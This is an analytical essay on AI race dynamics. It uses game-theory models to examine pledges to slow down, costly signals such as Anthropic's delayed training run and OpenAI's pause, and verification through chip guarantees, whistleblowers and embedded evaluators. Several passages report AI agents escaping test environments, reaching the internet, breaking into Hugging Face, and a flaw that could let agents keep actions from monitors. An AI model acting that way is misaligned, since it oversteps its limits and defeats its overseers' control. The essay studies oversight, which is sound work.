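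It's also doubtful that committed racers are rare enough for the helpful equilibrium to exist. In the numerical example, it disappears once more than about 8 per cent of players would race regardless. That threshold depends on the numbers chosen, but a company with impatient investors could easily put the chance that a rival is a committed racer above 8 per cent. Baliga and Sjöström exclude cases in which moving first brings a large advantage, because the game is then more likely to be a prisoner's dilemma. If recursive self-improvement would make a short lead permanent, as some argue, moving first would bring such an advantage.

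Another difficulty is that two developers that both announced "Hawk", meaning they would race, would have to understand this as a reason for both to slow down. Farrell and Rabin hold that listeners start from the ordinary meaning of words, so this is hard to believe without an established convention.

Both papers' main results assume that the players' private characteristics are independent. That is reasonable for ambition but less so for danger, since developers study similar systems and read much of the same research. If one discovers a serious risk, its rival probably faces it too. A warning can then change the rival's estimate of its own payoffs as well as its opinion of the developer that gave it. But a developer that means to race also benefits if its rivals are frightened into slowing down, so an unsupported warning is as self-serving as an unsupported pledge.

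### Knowing who is ahead

One might expect developers to behave more safely if they knew each other's progress. Armstrong and colleagues found that this knowledge can make a race more dangerous. In their model, teams give up safety for speed, and the importance of capability relative to risk-taking is *μ*. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity and importance of capability | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
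|---|---|---|---|
| Full enmity, *μ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Full enmity, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Half enmity, *μ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Risk is lowest in every row when teams don't know even their own capability, but developers can't choose to forget how good their own models are. In practice, they can only choose between the last two columns, keeping capabilities private or making them public. A team that knows only its own capability takes the most risk when it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. When both capabilities are public, the leader takes more risk if its rival is close behind than if the gap is large. Publishing capabilities is therefore more dangerous than keeping them private in the second row and safer in the third.

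In this model the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes that assumption by letting luck play a part. How much luck matters depends on a parameter *m*, called decisiveness. A state that outperforms its rival by *k* points wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*mk*)). A state with a lead of 0.1 therefore has a 55 per cent chance of winning if *m* is 2 and a more than 99 per cent chance if *m* is 50.

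They find that when states learn each other's capabilities, those that are far apart compete less, while those that are close cut safety drastically to win. The second effect dominates only when decisiveness is high. Otherwise, public information is safer than private information. An earlier version, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that Armstrong and colleagues' warning about public information holds only in highly decisive races.

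Whether AI is such a race is uncertain. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a technology is an iteration of an existing one, and low decisiveness when developers have to search widely for an idea that works. Training a larger version of a current model resembles the first case, while superintelligence might require a wide search. Roussel and colleagues similarly suggest that certainty about the capability needed might encourage a confident leader to race.

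Secrecy has its own dangers, because a state may race against a rival that is hardly competing. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the Manhattan Project, which continued despite some physicists' safety fears, partly because the American government didn't know how far Germany had got. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

These models also let each side choose its level of safety only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms continuously adjust their speed as they watch each other. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible once the leading firm's capability is ahead of that research. Hidden capabilities make mutual pacing harder to sustain in this model, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.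 Publishing progress may therefore help firms keep an agreement to slow down, even if it increases risk when there is no such agreement.

### What publication does to a pledge

Capability results also tell a rival what a pledge would mean for it. Suppose again that the leader would win 80 per cent of the time at equal pace, and that letting the laggard catch up adds no danger. The illustrative payoffs are then as follows:

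| Outcome | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow and the lead stays the same | 71 | 14 |
| Both slow after the laggard has caught up | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| Both race | 17 | −22 |
| This developer races alone from its present position | 45.5 | 12.5 |

The leader and the laggard can slow down equally, or the leader alone can wait. Both developers prefer either arrangement to a mutual race, but they disagree strongly about which is better. The laggard may reasonably see a proposal to slow down equally as an attempt to freeze the lead, and the leader may see a request to wait as an attempt to catch up. An offer that favors its proposer isn't necessarily insincere, since an honest developer would also prefer the terms that suit it.

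Whether each side would keep its word depends on the terms. A leader gets 3 points more by racing alone than by letting its rival draw level, so the laggard should doubt the leader's promise to wait. The laggard would keep to a freeze, but it would gain only 1.5 points by doing so. A compromise that reduced the leader's chance of winning to 65 per cent would be worth about 57 points to the leader and 28 to the laggard, and both would do clearly worse by racing alone. To negotiate such terms, the two sides need to know roughly how large the lead is.

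In the cooperative equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the leader waits while the follower races until the two are level. Whether waiting benefits the leader depends on what the follower does after catching up. In one of their examples, a leader that waits for a rival that will keep racing gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit flow, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. The leader therefore needs to know whether the follower intends to keep racing once they are level, and it can't learn that from published test results.

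Public results may not show who is ahead, because companies use models internally before they release them. A company that appears to be behind might propose a freeze because it secretly has the best model. The offer may make rivals suspicious, since a freeze is most attractive to whoever has the largest hidden lead. Publishing internal results would reduce this suspicion if outsiders could trust them.

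Risk assessments have a different effect because they can change what the rival wants. In the illustrative model, adding ten percentage points to the risks of racing turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. A published assessment that raised both developers' estimates by that much would give each a reason to keep a pledge it would otherwise have broken. Reassuring results could do the opposite, and would give a rival good reason to doubt that the publisher still meant to slow down.

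To have this effect, an assessment must contain evidence that a rival can check, for instance by repeating the tests on its own models. Even then, the two sides may draw different conclusions, since Rendall and colleagues expect people who are trying to act responsibly to disagree about what is safe. A developer that wants others to slow down can also publish only its alarming results. It could make such selective publication harder by promising in advance to publish every assessment on a fixed schedule, including those that weaken the case for its own pledge.

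## Restraint that costs something before the rival answers

A racer can publish alarming test results almost as easily as it can make a pledge. Halting a training run requires a much larger sacrifice, so a rival may learn something from it. But racers sometimes have more to gain from being believed than sincere developers do, and even a large sacrifice can then be worth imitating. The credibility of restraint therefore depends on the kind of sacrifice as well as its size.

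### Costs paid at once and costs paid on breach

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A government *sinks costs* when it takes a loss immediately, whatever it does later. It *ties its hands* when it will lose something only if it breaks its word, for instance because voters will hold it to a public promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that mobilising troops does both, because it uses up resources and also changes what a later war would be worth. Fearon studied threats, and in his model leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely.

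An AI developer sinks a cost by scrapping a half-trained model. It ties its hands by depositing money that it will forfeit if it exceeds a limit on training.

The illustrative model shows why sunk costs are a poor test of intentions. The table compares a sincere developer from the stag hunt with two kinds of racer. The optimist thinks the risks of racing are ten percentage points lower than the sincere developer does. The ambitious racer agrees with the sincere developer about the risks but values winning at 200 instead of 100.

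| | Sincere developer | Optimistic racer | Ambitious racer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain if the rival slows instead of racing | 45 | 40.5 | 65 |
| Loss from slowing while the rival races | 7.5 | 10.5 | 25 |

Suppose a developer can burn money in public, and a rival convinced by this would slow down with probability 1/4. The sincere developer would burn up to 11.25 points (a quarter of 45), the optimist about 10.1 and the ambitious racer 16.25. Burning 11 points would thus distinguish the sincere developer from the optimist, but not from the ambitious racer, which would match any amount the sincere developer was willing to burn.

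A penalty for breach doesn't have to reveal anything about the developer. If a developer lost 11 points by racing against a slow rival, neither kind of racer would do it, so the rival would not need to know which kind it faced.

### How large the first step must be

Andrew Kydd, another political scientist, modelled a third possibility in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). Two players who distrust each other first cooperate on something small, then use the result to decide whether to cooperate on the rest. The first concession has to be small enough that a sincere player would risk it but large enough that an insincere one would refuse.

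Kydd's players both choose in each round. In a simpler version, one developer goes first and slows down on a share *a* of its work while its rival races. If this convinces the rival, it slows down on the remaining share with probability *t*, and the developer sees its answer before choosing its own pace for the rest. Otherwise both race. Assume that the gains and losses in the table shrink in proportion to the share of work involved, which is a considerable simplification for a catastrophe. Then

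- the sincere developer takes the first step if 7.5*a* ≤ 45*t*(1 − *a*)
- the optimistic racer refuses to take it if 10.5*a* ≥ 40.5*t*(1 − *a*)

If *t* is 1/4, the first condition requires *a* to be at most 60 per cent and the second requires it to be at least 49 per cent. Both kinds of developer would take a step below 49 per cent, so the rival would learn nothing from it, and neither would take one above 60 per cent. If the rival is more likely to respond, the step has to be larger because racers are more tempted to pretend. With *t* at 1/2, it must cover between 66 and 75 per cent of the work.

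The same step also exposes the ambitious racer, which would refuse anything above 39 per cent when *t* is 1/4. It wants the rival's restraint more than the others do, but it also loses more by falling behind. Giving up part of a lead is therefore a better signal than giving up money.

Kydd applied his model to the end of the Cold War. He argued that Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions, including the large unilateral troop cuts he announced in December 1988, reassured Western leaders because a more aggressive Soviet government would not have made them.

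The psychologist Charles Osgood had proposed a practical version in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). One side announces a modest unilateral step, carries it out on schedule without waiting for a promise in return, lets the other side verify it, and invites a similar step in response. If the other side responds, the next step can be bigger. No step should leave the first side unable to defend itself. Kydd's second inequality suggests that the plan could fail if the steps stay small, because a racer could take a long series of them too. The steps have to grow until a racer would stop taking them.

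### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the initial stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei said the company mainly wanted time to secure its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and to improve alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend). He said Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

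The delay affected one large training run. The Japanese outlet Mynavi News reported that Anthropic had moved the start from November to January and that smaller-scale internal research was continuing. The company had also transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams responsible for pretraining, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and running the models, and was transferring more than 100 others. Anthropic kept releasing products. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by a software developer who uses Anthropic's models, lists releases on 22 September and 9 November.

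Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it, which looks close to the smallest informative step in the example above. But *a* is a share of all the work that affects the race, and much of that work continued during the delay. Moving staff off the teams that make models more capable may be a better signal than the delay, though Anthropic can move them back.

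Anthropic has also been speeding up. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that the company is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if Anthropic lost six weeks of a year, at that pace it would make as much progress in the other 46 as it would have made in 92 weeks at the old one. So even with the delay, it is probably progressing at least as fast as it was a year earlier, though more slowly than it had planned.

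Investors don't seem to have minded the announcement. Anthropic had been listed for eleven days, and its shares closed 15.9 per cent higher that day. If the announcement caused the rise, it brought a benefit that a racer would also want. But the rise is weak evidence that the announcement helped. Tech Trenches notes that a major index provider was adding the company to its indexes the same day, which forces some funds to buy.

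### Whether a racer would have delayed too

Outsiders can't confirm much of this. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining start. The company also decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough. An evaluator with employee-like access might be able to check the dates. However, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts in his newsletter, thezvi, that companies are giving evaluators all the access they promised.

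The best outside evidence that Anthropic delayed something is a document it filed in October for its stock market listing. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in pretraining a new frontier model and warned that pauses could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors. The critic at Tech Trenches takes this to be the same delay and believes it happened, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. In Fearon's terms, that liability ties Anthropic's hands in a way that an essay by its chief executive doesn't. But the liability only covers whether the statement is true and doesn't oblige Anthropic to delay again.

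The filing also suggests a more ordinary motive, since Anthropic told investors that it was protecting its weights and intellectual property from theft. A developer that intended to race would also want this protection, because theft of the weights would erase much of its lead. The company also disclosed that four of its models had got out of their test environments and into real computer systems, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. Amodei denied that an incident had prompted the delay and said that Anthropic was holding itself to a higher safety standard.

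Some critics suspect a political motive. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, disagreed, judging that Clark and Amodei meant what they said. Tech Trenches repeats the accusation. Amodei announced the delay alongside proposals for legislation whose costs a rich company can bear more easily than a new one. The blogger also finds that Anthropic's warnings this year have all come around the time of a product launch or a fundraising event.

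Companies can lobby without postponing a training run, so this motive explains the delay less well than the security work does. But the security motive alone weakens the signal considerably. If half of all racers in Anthropic's position would have delayed to protect their weights, a rival that initially thought Anthropic was 50 per cent likely to be sincere should raise that estimate to 67 per cent at most.

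A developer that sincerely delays once may not do so again. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also on thezvi, Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not limit the pace of frontier development alone and that its business plan depends on using AI to improve AI. He also thinks the company played down to investors how much it would sacrifice for safety. When a company describes its sacrifices differently to investors and to the public, its rivals have to decide which description to believe.

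An earlier decision by Anthropic may have been a bigger sacrifice. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. This delayed a release rather than the development of the next model. Amodei was also describing the delay months afterwards, whereas under Osgood's plan the rival would have known in advance.

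Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects such choices to influence rivals in another way. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If so, a rival benefits from copying Anthropic even if it doubts Anthropic's motives. This incentive seems more likely to spread practices that are cheap and attractive to staff than to spread long delays. Amodei admits that the method works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that it also draws others into racing towards superintelligence.

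### The 14-day wait

Anthropic is also trying out a second restriction, under which it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Mynavi News reports that the company can still use the model for security and safety research during the wait if it has found the model safe for internal use, and that human researchers will have time to study it. Amodei presents this as a first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and wants the law to set a minimum wait of roughly 60 to 90 days.

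The wait sets Anthropic back by less than 14 days of progress, because its researchers can presumably keep using the previous model. The setback would grow if each new model were much better at AI research than the last, which is also when the restriction would matter most. Unlike the delayed training run, the wait recurs with every frontier model, so a racing developer would have to accept the setback each time to imitate it.

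But a racer could claim to be waiting. Tech Trenches points out that no outsider has committed to checking the 14 days or publishing a record of which projects used the model. Anthropic also decides which research counts as capabilities and which as safety, and the same experiment can often serve both. The security motive explains this measure less well than it explains the delay. A better explanation is that Anthropic wants to show that a longer wait required by law would be workable, which is compatible with sincerity. Still, until somebody can check the wait, a rival should treat it as little more than cheap talk.

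### OpenAI's September pause

In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of those models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Some work with agents continued during the pause, as OpenAI had teams of them try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these before ending the pause.

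Eleven days is about a quarter of Anthropic's six weeks, though OpenAI stopped a broader range of work on its best models. This was OpenAI's second interruption in two months. In August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold. Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026) reports that Altman argued on 14 September, before the second pause, that safety measures have significant costs and that AI should progress more slowly than it could.

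A rival can nevertheless learn little from the pause about whether OpenAI would slow down to keep a pledge. OpenAI's agents had already broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and the company has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. OpenAI may well have acted responsibly, but it was repairing a known fault, and most developers that cared only about winning would also have stopped after a second containment failure, to avoid lawsuits, angry customers and government intervention.

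Outsiders learned more about OpenAI's weaknesses than about the pause. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported on 22 October that a pilot review had found several flaws in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

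The timing of the announcement also made it hard for rivals to reciprocate the pause. OpenAI said on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October. For about three weeks, a rival could have slowed down in response to a pause that was already over. A first step can start the kind of sequence Osgood proposed only if the other side knows when that step begins and ends.

### How a state could show that it would not dominate others

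A state can also reassure a rival without slowing down. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could show that it would not use an AI advantage to threaten other countries' survival, even if it could. Their "restraint" concerns how a state uses AI rather than how fast it develops it. Such restraint still matters for pledges to slow down, because a government that fears domination may race recklessly to keep up. Patell and Guest mainly worry that such a government might instead start a preventive war.

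They see two obstacles. First, power changes the value of everything else. A reputation or a sum of money that constrains the United States today might seem trivial once the country has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it can get its way in every domain and keep that position. Second, intentions change. A new president may want different things, and the same president may want more once domination becomes possible.

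Sunk costs also fail in their formal model. Suppose a preventive war would cost the United States 20 and an aggressive American government would value domination at 100. A peaceful government would sacrifice up to 20 to prevent the war, while an aggressive one would sacrifice up to 120, because it also expects to dominate afterwards. The aggressive government would therefore match any sacrifice the peaceful one would make. Costs spread over later instalments have the same weakness if the government must bear them whatever it does.

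A penalty for attempting domination could work, but in this example it would have to be at least 100, and public promises are unlikely to create one that large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit, and foreign governments might no longer be able to punish the United States. Patell and Guest regard diplomacy as useful for negotiating stronger commitments and for renewing assurances as governments change, but a government can give private assurances whether or not it means them.

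They propose combining several measures, of which the last three in this table are speculative.

| Measure | How it would reassure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Write respect for sovereignty into the rules that AI models are trained to follow | Models would be more likely to refuse to help dominate another country | Users often get round such rules, and other states can't easily rule out altered or secret models |
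| Use hardware to block dangerous capabilities | AI could not directly design certain weapons or attacks | The technology may take years, and general research ability can still lead to weapons |
| Appoint officials with a record of restraint | Their careers are evidence of what they want | They may leave office or change once they have more power |
| Reduce secrecy around AI-derived weapons | More members of Congress could object | The reform itself could suggest that such weapons are coming |
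| Give Congress more control over first strikes and covert action | A president who ignored it would pay a higher political price | Legal definitions based on troops and long operations could miss a fast AI-enabled strike |
| Put assets in escrow with a third party | The United States would lose them if it broke its word | A large enough deposit may be politically impossible, and a dominant state might take it back |
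| Build weapons that can fire only after an attack | They could not carry out a first strike | Either side might deceive the sensors, and other weapons would remain |
| Disable key American assets automatically after a first strike | Aggression would bring its own punishment | A false alarm could be disastrous, and new systems might lack the trigger |

Patell and Guest consider escrow one of the more promising costly signals because, in principle, the deposit can be as large as necessary. But an ordinary deposit must eventually be returned, and an aggressive government could wait until then to attack. They therefore suggest housing many AI chips in a country over which the United States has little control. American developers could use the chips remotely for as long as they liked, but the host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked. They acknowledge that such arrangements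 are far outside current policy and that it's not obvious the United States should accept them.

Their proposals are more useful if the rival is uncertain whether the United States will gain a decisive advantage. Suppose the rival would lose 100 if dominated and 20 in a preventive war, so that it attacks if it sees more than a 20 per cent chance of being dominated. It sees a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible and, if so, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get one first. If it is 90 per cent sure that the United States would then use the advantage, the overall chance of domination is 22.5 per cent and it attacks. Imperfect measures that lowered the 90 per cent to 60 would reduce the overall chance to 15 per cent, which is enough to prevent the war. If the rival were certain that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage, the same measures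 would leave the chance at 60 per cent, and it would still attack.

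## Verifying that a rival has slowed down

Better checks on measures such as Anthropic's delayed training run would give a rival firmer evidence of what the company was doing. They would also change what a developer gains by cheating.

### What detection does to the payoffs

Racing is the dominant action in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 10 for racing alone, 9 for mutual slowing, 7 for mutual racing and 0 for slowing alone. Suppose two developers in this game agree to slow down, and let *d* now be the probability that a developer discovers its rival's cheating early enough to resume its own work. Both then get 7, as if they had raced from the start. A developer that cheats on a slowing rival expects

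10(1 − *d*) + 7*d* = 10 − 3*d*

Keeping the agreement yields 9, so slowing is the best reply to a slowing rival once *d* is at least 1/3. Detection also protects the developer that keeps its word, which now expects 7*d* against a cheating rival instead of 0. With *p* again standing for the probability that the rival slows, slowing is worthwhile if

9*p* + 7*d*(1 − *p*) ≥ (10 − 3*d*)*p* + 7(1 − *p*), that is, if *p* ≥ 7(1 − *d*)/(6 − 4*d*)

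The last column of the table gives the threshold for Aumann's stag hunt, where racing alone pays 8 instead of 10.

| Chance of detection (*d*) | Cheating on a slowing rival | Slowing against a cheat | Threshold belief | Threshold in Aumann's game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | Slowing never pays | 0.875 |
| 1/3 | 9 | 2.3 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 3.5 | 0.875 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 7.6 | 5.6 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
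| 0.9 | 7.3 | 6.3 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

An even chance of detection turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt with the same threshold that Aumann's game has without checks. A developer that puts *p* at one half should slow down only if *d* is at least 0.8.

Monitoring can also raise false alarms. If a false alarm ends a genuine slowdown with probability *f*, mutual slowing is worth only 9 − 2*f*, and *d* has to be at least (1 + 2*f*)/3. When *f* is 25 per cent, the minimum *d* rises from 33 to 50 per cent. More sensitive monitoring may catch more cheats but also break up more honest agreements, so it is not always better.

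The formulas assume that a developer caught cheating returns to an equal race. Cheating would be less attractive if the developer were also fined or otherwise sanctioned, and more attractive if it kept any of its lead.

### Breakout time

Detection is useful only if it comes before the violator gains a decisive advantage. Breakout time is how long the violator needs to gain that advantage after it starts to cheat.

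Suppose the two developers check on each other once a month, each check has a 30 per cent chance of exposing a cheat, and the victim then needs a month to restart its own work. If breakout takes six months, five checks come in time, and *d* is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.83. A developer should then slow down if it is at least 44 per cent sure that its rival will do the same. If breakout takes three months, only two checks come in time, *d* falls to 0.51, and the developer has to be at least 87 per cent sure. If breakout takes two months, *d* is 0.30 even though each check is still as likely to expose a cheat, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

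Recursive self-improvement could considerably shorten breakout time, which is how long a party that breaks its pledge would need to gain a decisive advantage. An agreement made while models are still far from giving anyone that advantage leaves more time to respond to cheating than one made at the last moment. A party that keeps its pledge can also protect itself by keeping chips and staff ready to resume work. But those reserves would also help it cheat, so its rival may not find them reassuring.

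Companies may have more time than states. The leading American companies are so close that a few months of secret work could change which of them is ahead. Such a lead might win customers without being decisive. A company can try to win back lost customers, but a state that has lost its nuclear deterrent may not get a second chance.

### What an observer would have to see

A pledge to slow down could cover at least four activities, and they differ a lot in how visible they are from outside.

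| Activity | Traces outside the company | What only insiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Chip purchases, electricity use, new data centres | Whether the chips are training a model or serving customers |
| Research done by AI systems | Almost none | How much computing power the systems use, and for what |
| Algorithmic progress | None until a better model comes out | Training results and the methods behind them |
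| Internal use of unreleased models | None, unless something goes wrong | Which teams use them and since when |

METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. But Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone who looks only at public models can still argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. That argument fails once unreleased models are included. A rival that judged Anthropic by its releases could have mistaken the acceleration for steady progress, and could presumably miss a slowdown in the same way.

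Training runs are the easiest of the four to see, but a limit on their size would cover less and less as methods improved.

In their July 2026 petition, the employees conceded that much of this machinery doesn't exist. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes their statement that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". It also reports that, according to experts, the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules at once.

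*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, analyses several possible agreements between states and ways to verify them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification for work that uses thousands of advanced chips. One layer is built into the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They conclude that states could eventually verify compliance this way, but some of the technology has yet to be built or tested against determined opponents.

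### Counting chips and building guarantees into them

The simplest technical method is to record who made each advanced chip, who bought it and which data centre it is in. These records limit how large a secret project can be, but they don't show what the registered chips are being used for. An inspector who can account for 95 per cent of a company's computing power still has to work out what the other 5 per cent could train.

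*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a way to check whether a rival has slowed down. Each AI chip would carry a second processor, protected against tampering, that could make verifiable claims about what the chip had done and would do. A developer or state could then learn, for instance, that a group of a rival's chips had not trained any model above an agreed size, without seeing the model itself.

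The scheme also requires keeping track of chips, because a violator might divert them to a secret site, build some without the second processor, or stockpile older ones. Aarne and Petrie therefore want an international body to keep a registry of chip factories, AI chips and data centres. Inspectors would be permanently present in the factories, and testers would examine a small random sample of finished devices. If they tested one device in a thousand, and the test never missed a compromised one, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. By the same formula, the chance is under 10 per cent for a batch of 100 and over 99 per cent for a batch of 5,000.

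These odds suit a limit on large training runs, because a violator would have to compromise many chips. But Aarne and Petrie say that a few compromised chips would be enough to break rules on fine-tuning or deploying a model, and that a single chip might be enough to steal a model. A pledge about how a company uses its internal models would therefore be much harder to enforce through hardware than a pledge about pretraining.

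The technology is still a proposal. Security modules already on the market perform some of the functions, but their makers designed them to resist commercial threats, not a hostile state with years to find a flaw. Aarne and Petrie think a basic version could spread fairly quickly, but that very high assurance would take longer. The parties may not have that long if breakout time is shrinking.

### What staff could report

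A company's employees can notice things that satellites and chip registries cannot. Suppose that 300 people know about a secret training run and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in time. The chance that at least one does is 95 per cent. Assuming independence is probably too optimistic, because colleagues influence one another, but a secret shared by hundreds of people is still hard to keep.

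Automated research, the development that most worries people who want to slow down, weakens this safeguard because it would remove many of the witnesses. If AI systems do most of the work and only 30 people know about the run, the chance falls to 26 per cent.

Employees also need to be able to tell someone who knows enough to recognise a violation. This is one reason for the proposal to place outside assessors inside the companies, which has made more progress than any other proposal.

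### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to a company. Amodei called such access "the key step for *verifiability*" of any commitment to pacing, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Under his plan, evaluators would check that a company keeps its commitments as well as assess its models.

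Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings on its risks, incidents and practices, though it can require narrow redactions.

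METR alone has this degree of access. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio is in the lowest tier, where it investigates narrow questions and needs approval before it publishes. Evaluators in the middle tier will see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.

METR's record offers some reassurance to a rival that worries evaluators chosen by Anthropic would be reluctant to report a broken promise. In a review in May, METR (2026) found that part of Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, it criticised the small sample and the framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on.

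METR's later work also comes close to what a pacing agreement would need. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) is based on months of research into how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz, the estimate is a doubling, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If two companies promised to cut their research speed by a quarter, an estimate this uncertain could not show whether they had done so. A promise not to start a particular training run before a given date would be much easier to check.

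### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

Altman matched Amodei's pledge on the day it appeared. Two months later, on 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research is studying whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards. METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce is reviewing the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire is analysing what happens inside models during training.

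The table compares the terms of METR's work at Anthropic with those of Apollo's at OpenAI. It draws on CNA, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Duration | Continuing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months |
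| Access | Roughly that of internal risk teams | Agreed questions, models and periods |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds on technical, security or intellectual property grounds |
| Publication | Anthropic may redact narrowly, and METR may dispute this publicly | OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, and Apollo may explain how this limits its conclusions |

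OpenAI has agreed not to hide information merely because it is unfavourable. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of partners but still concludes that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz also thinks that Goodfire's part looks like contract work, since its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers.

The sharpest criticism concerns access to employees and their messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.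 That would discourage anyone who wanted to report a secret training run. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm it.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

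If a rival wants to know whether OpenAI has slowed down, what the assessments cover is a bigger problem than the restrictions. OpenAI says the first phase deals with alignment and safeguards, so Apollo could do excellent work and still have nothing to report about how fast OpenAI is developing AI. The pilots are also temporary (Transluce's lasts six weeks), so a company that intended to cheat could wait for the assessors to leave.

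Other companies have promised less. Anthropic describes the White House accord of September as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, which doesn't require anyone to be embedded. Google and Meta, like Anthropic and OpenAI, did give METR access to their most capable internal models earlier in the year, for the risk assessment described in METR's *Progress Report* (2026). But a pledge to slow down needs somebody who can keep checking, because a single assessment only shows what a company had at the time.

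### Limits based on perplexity

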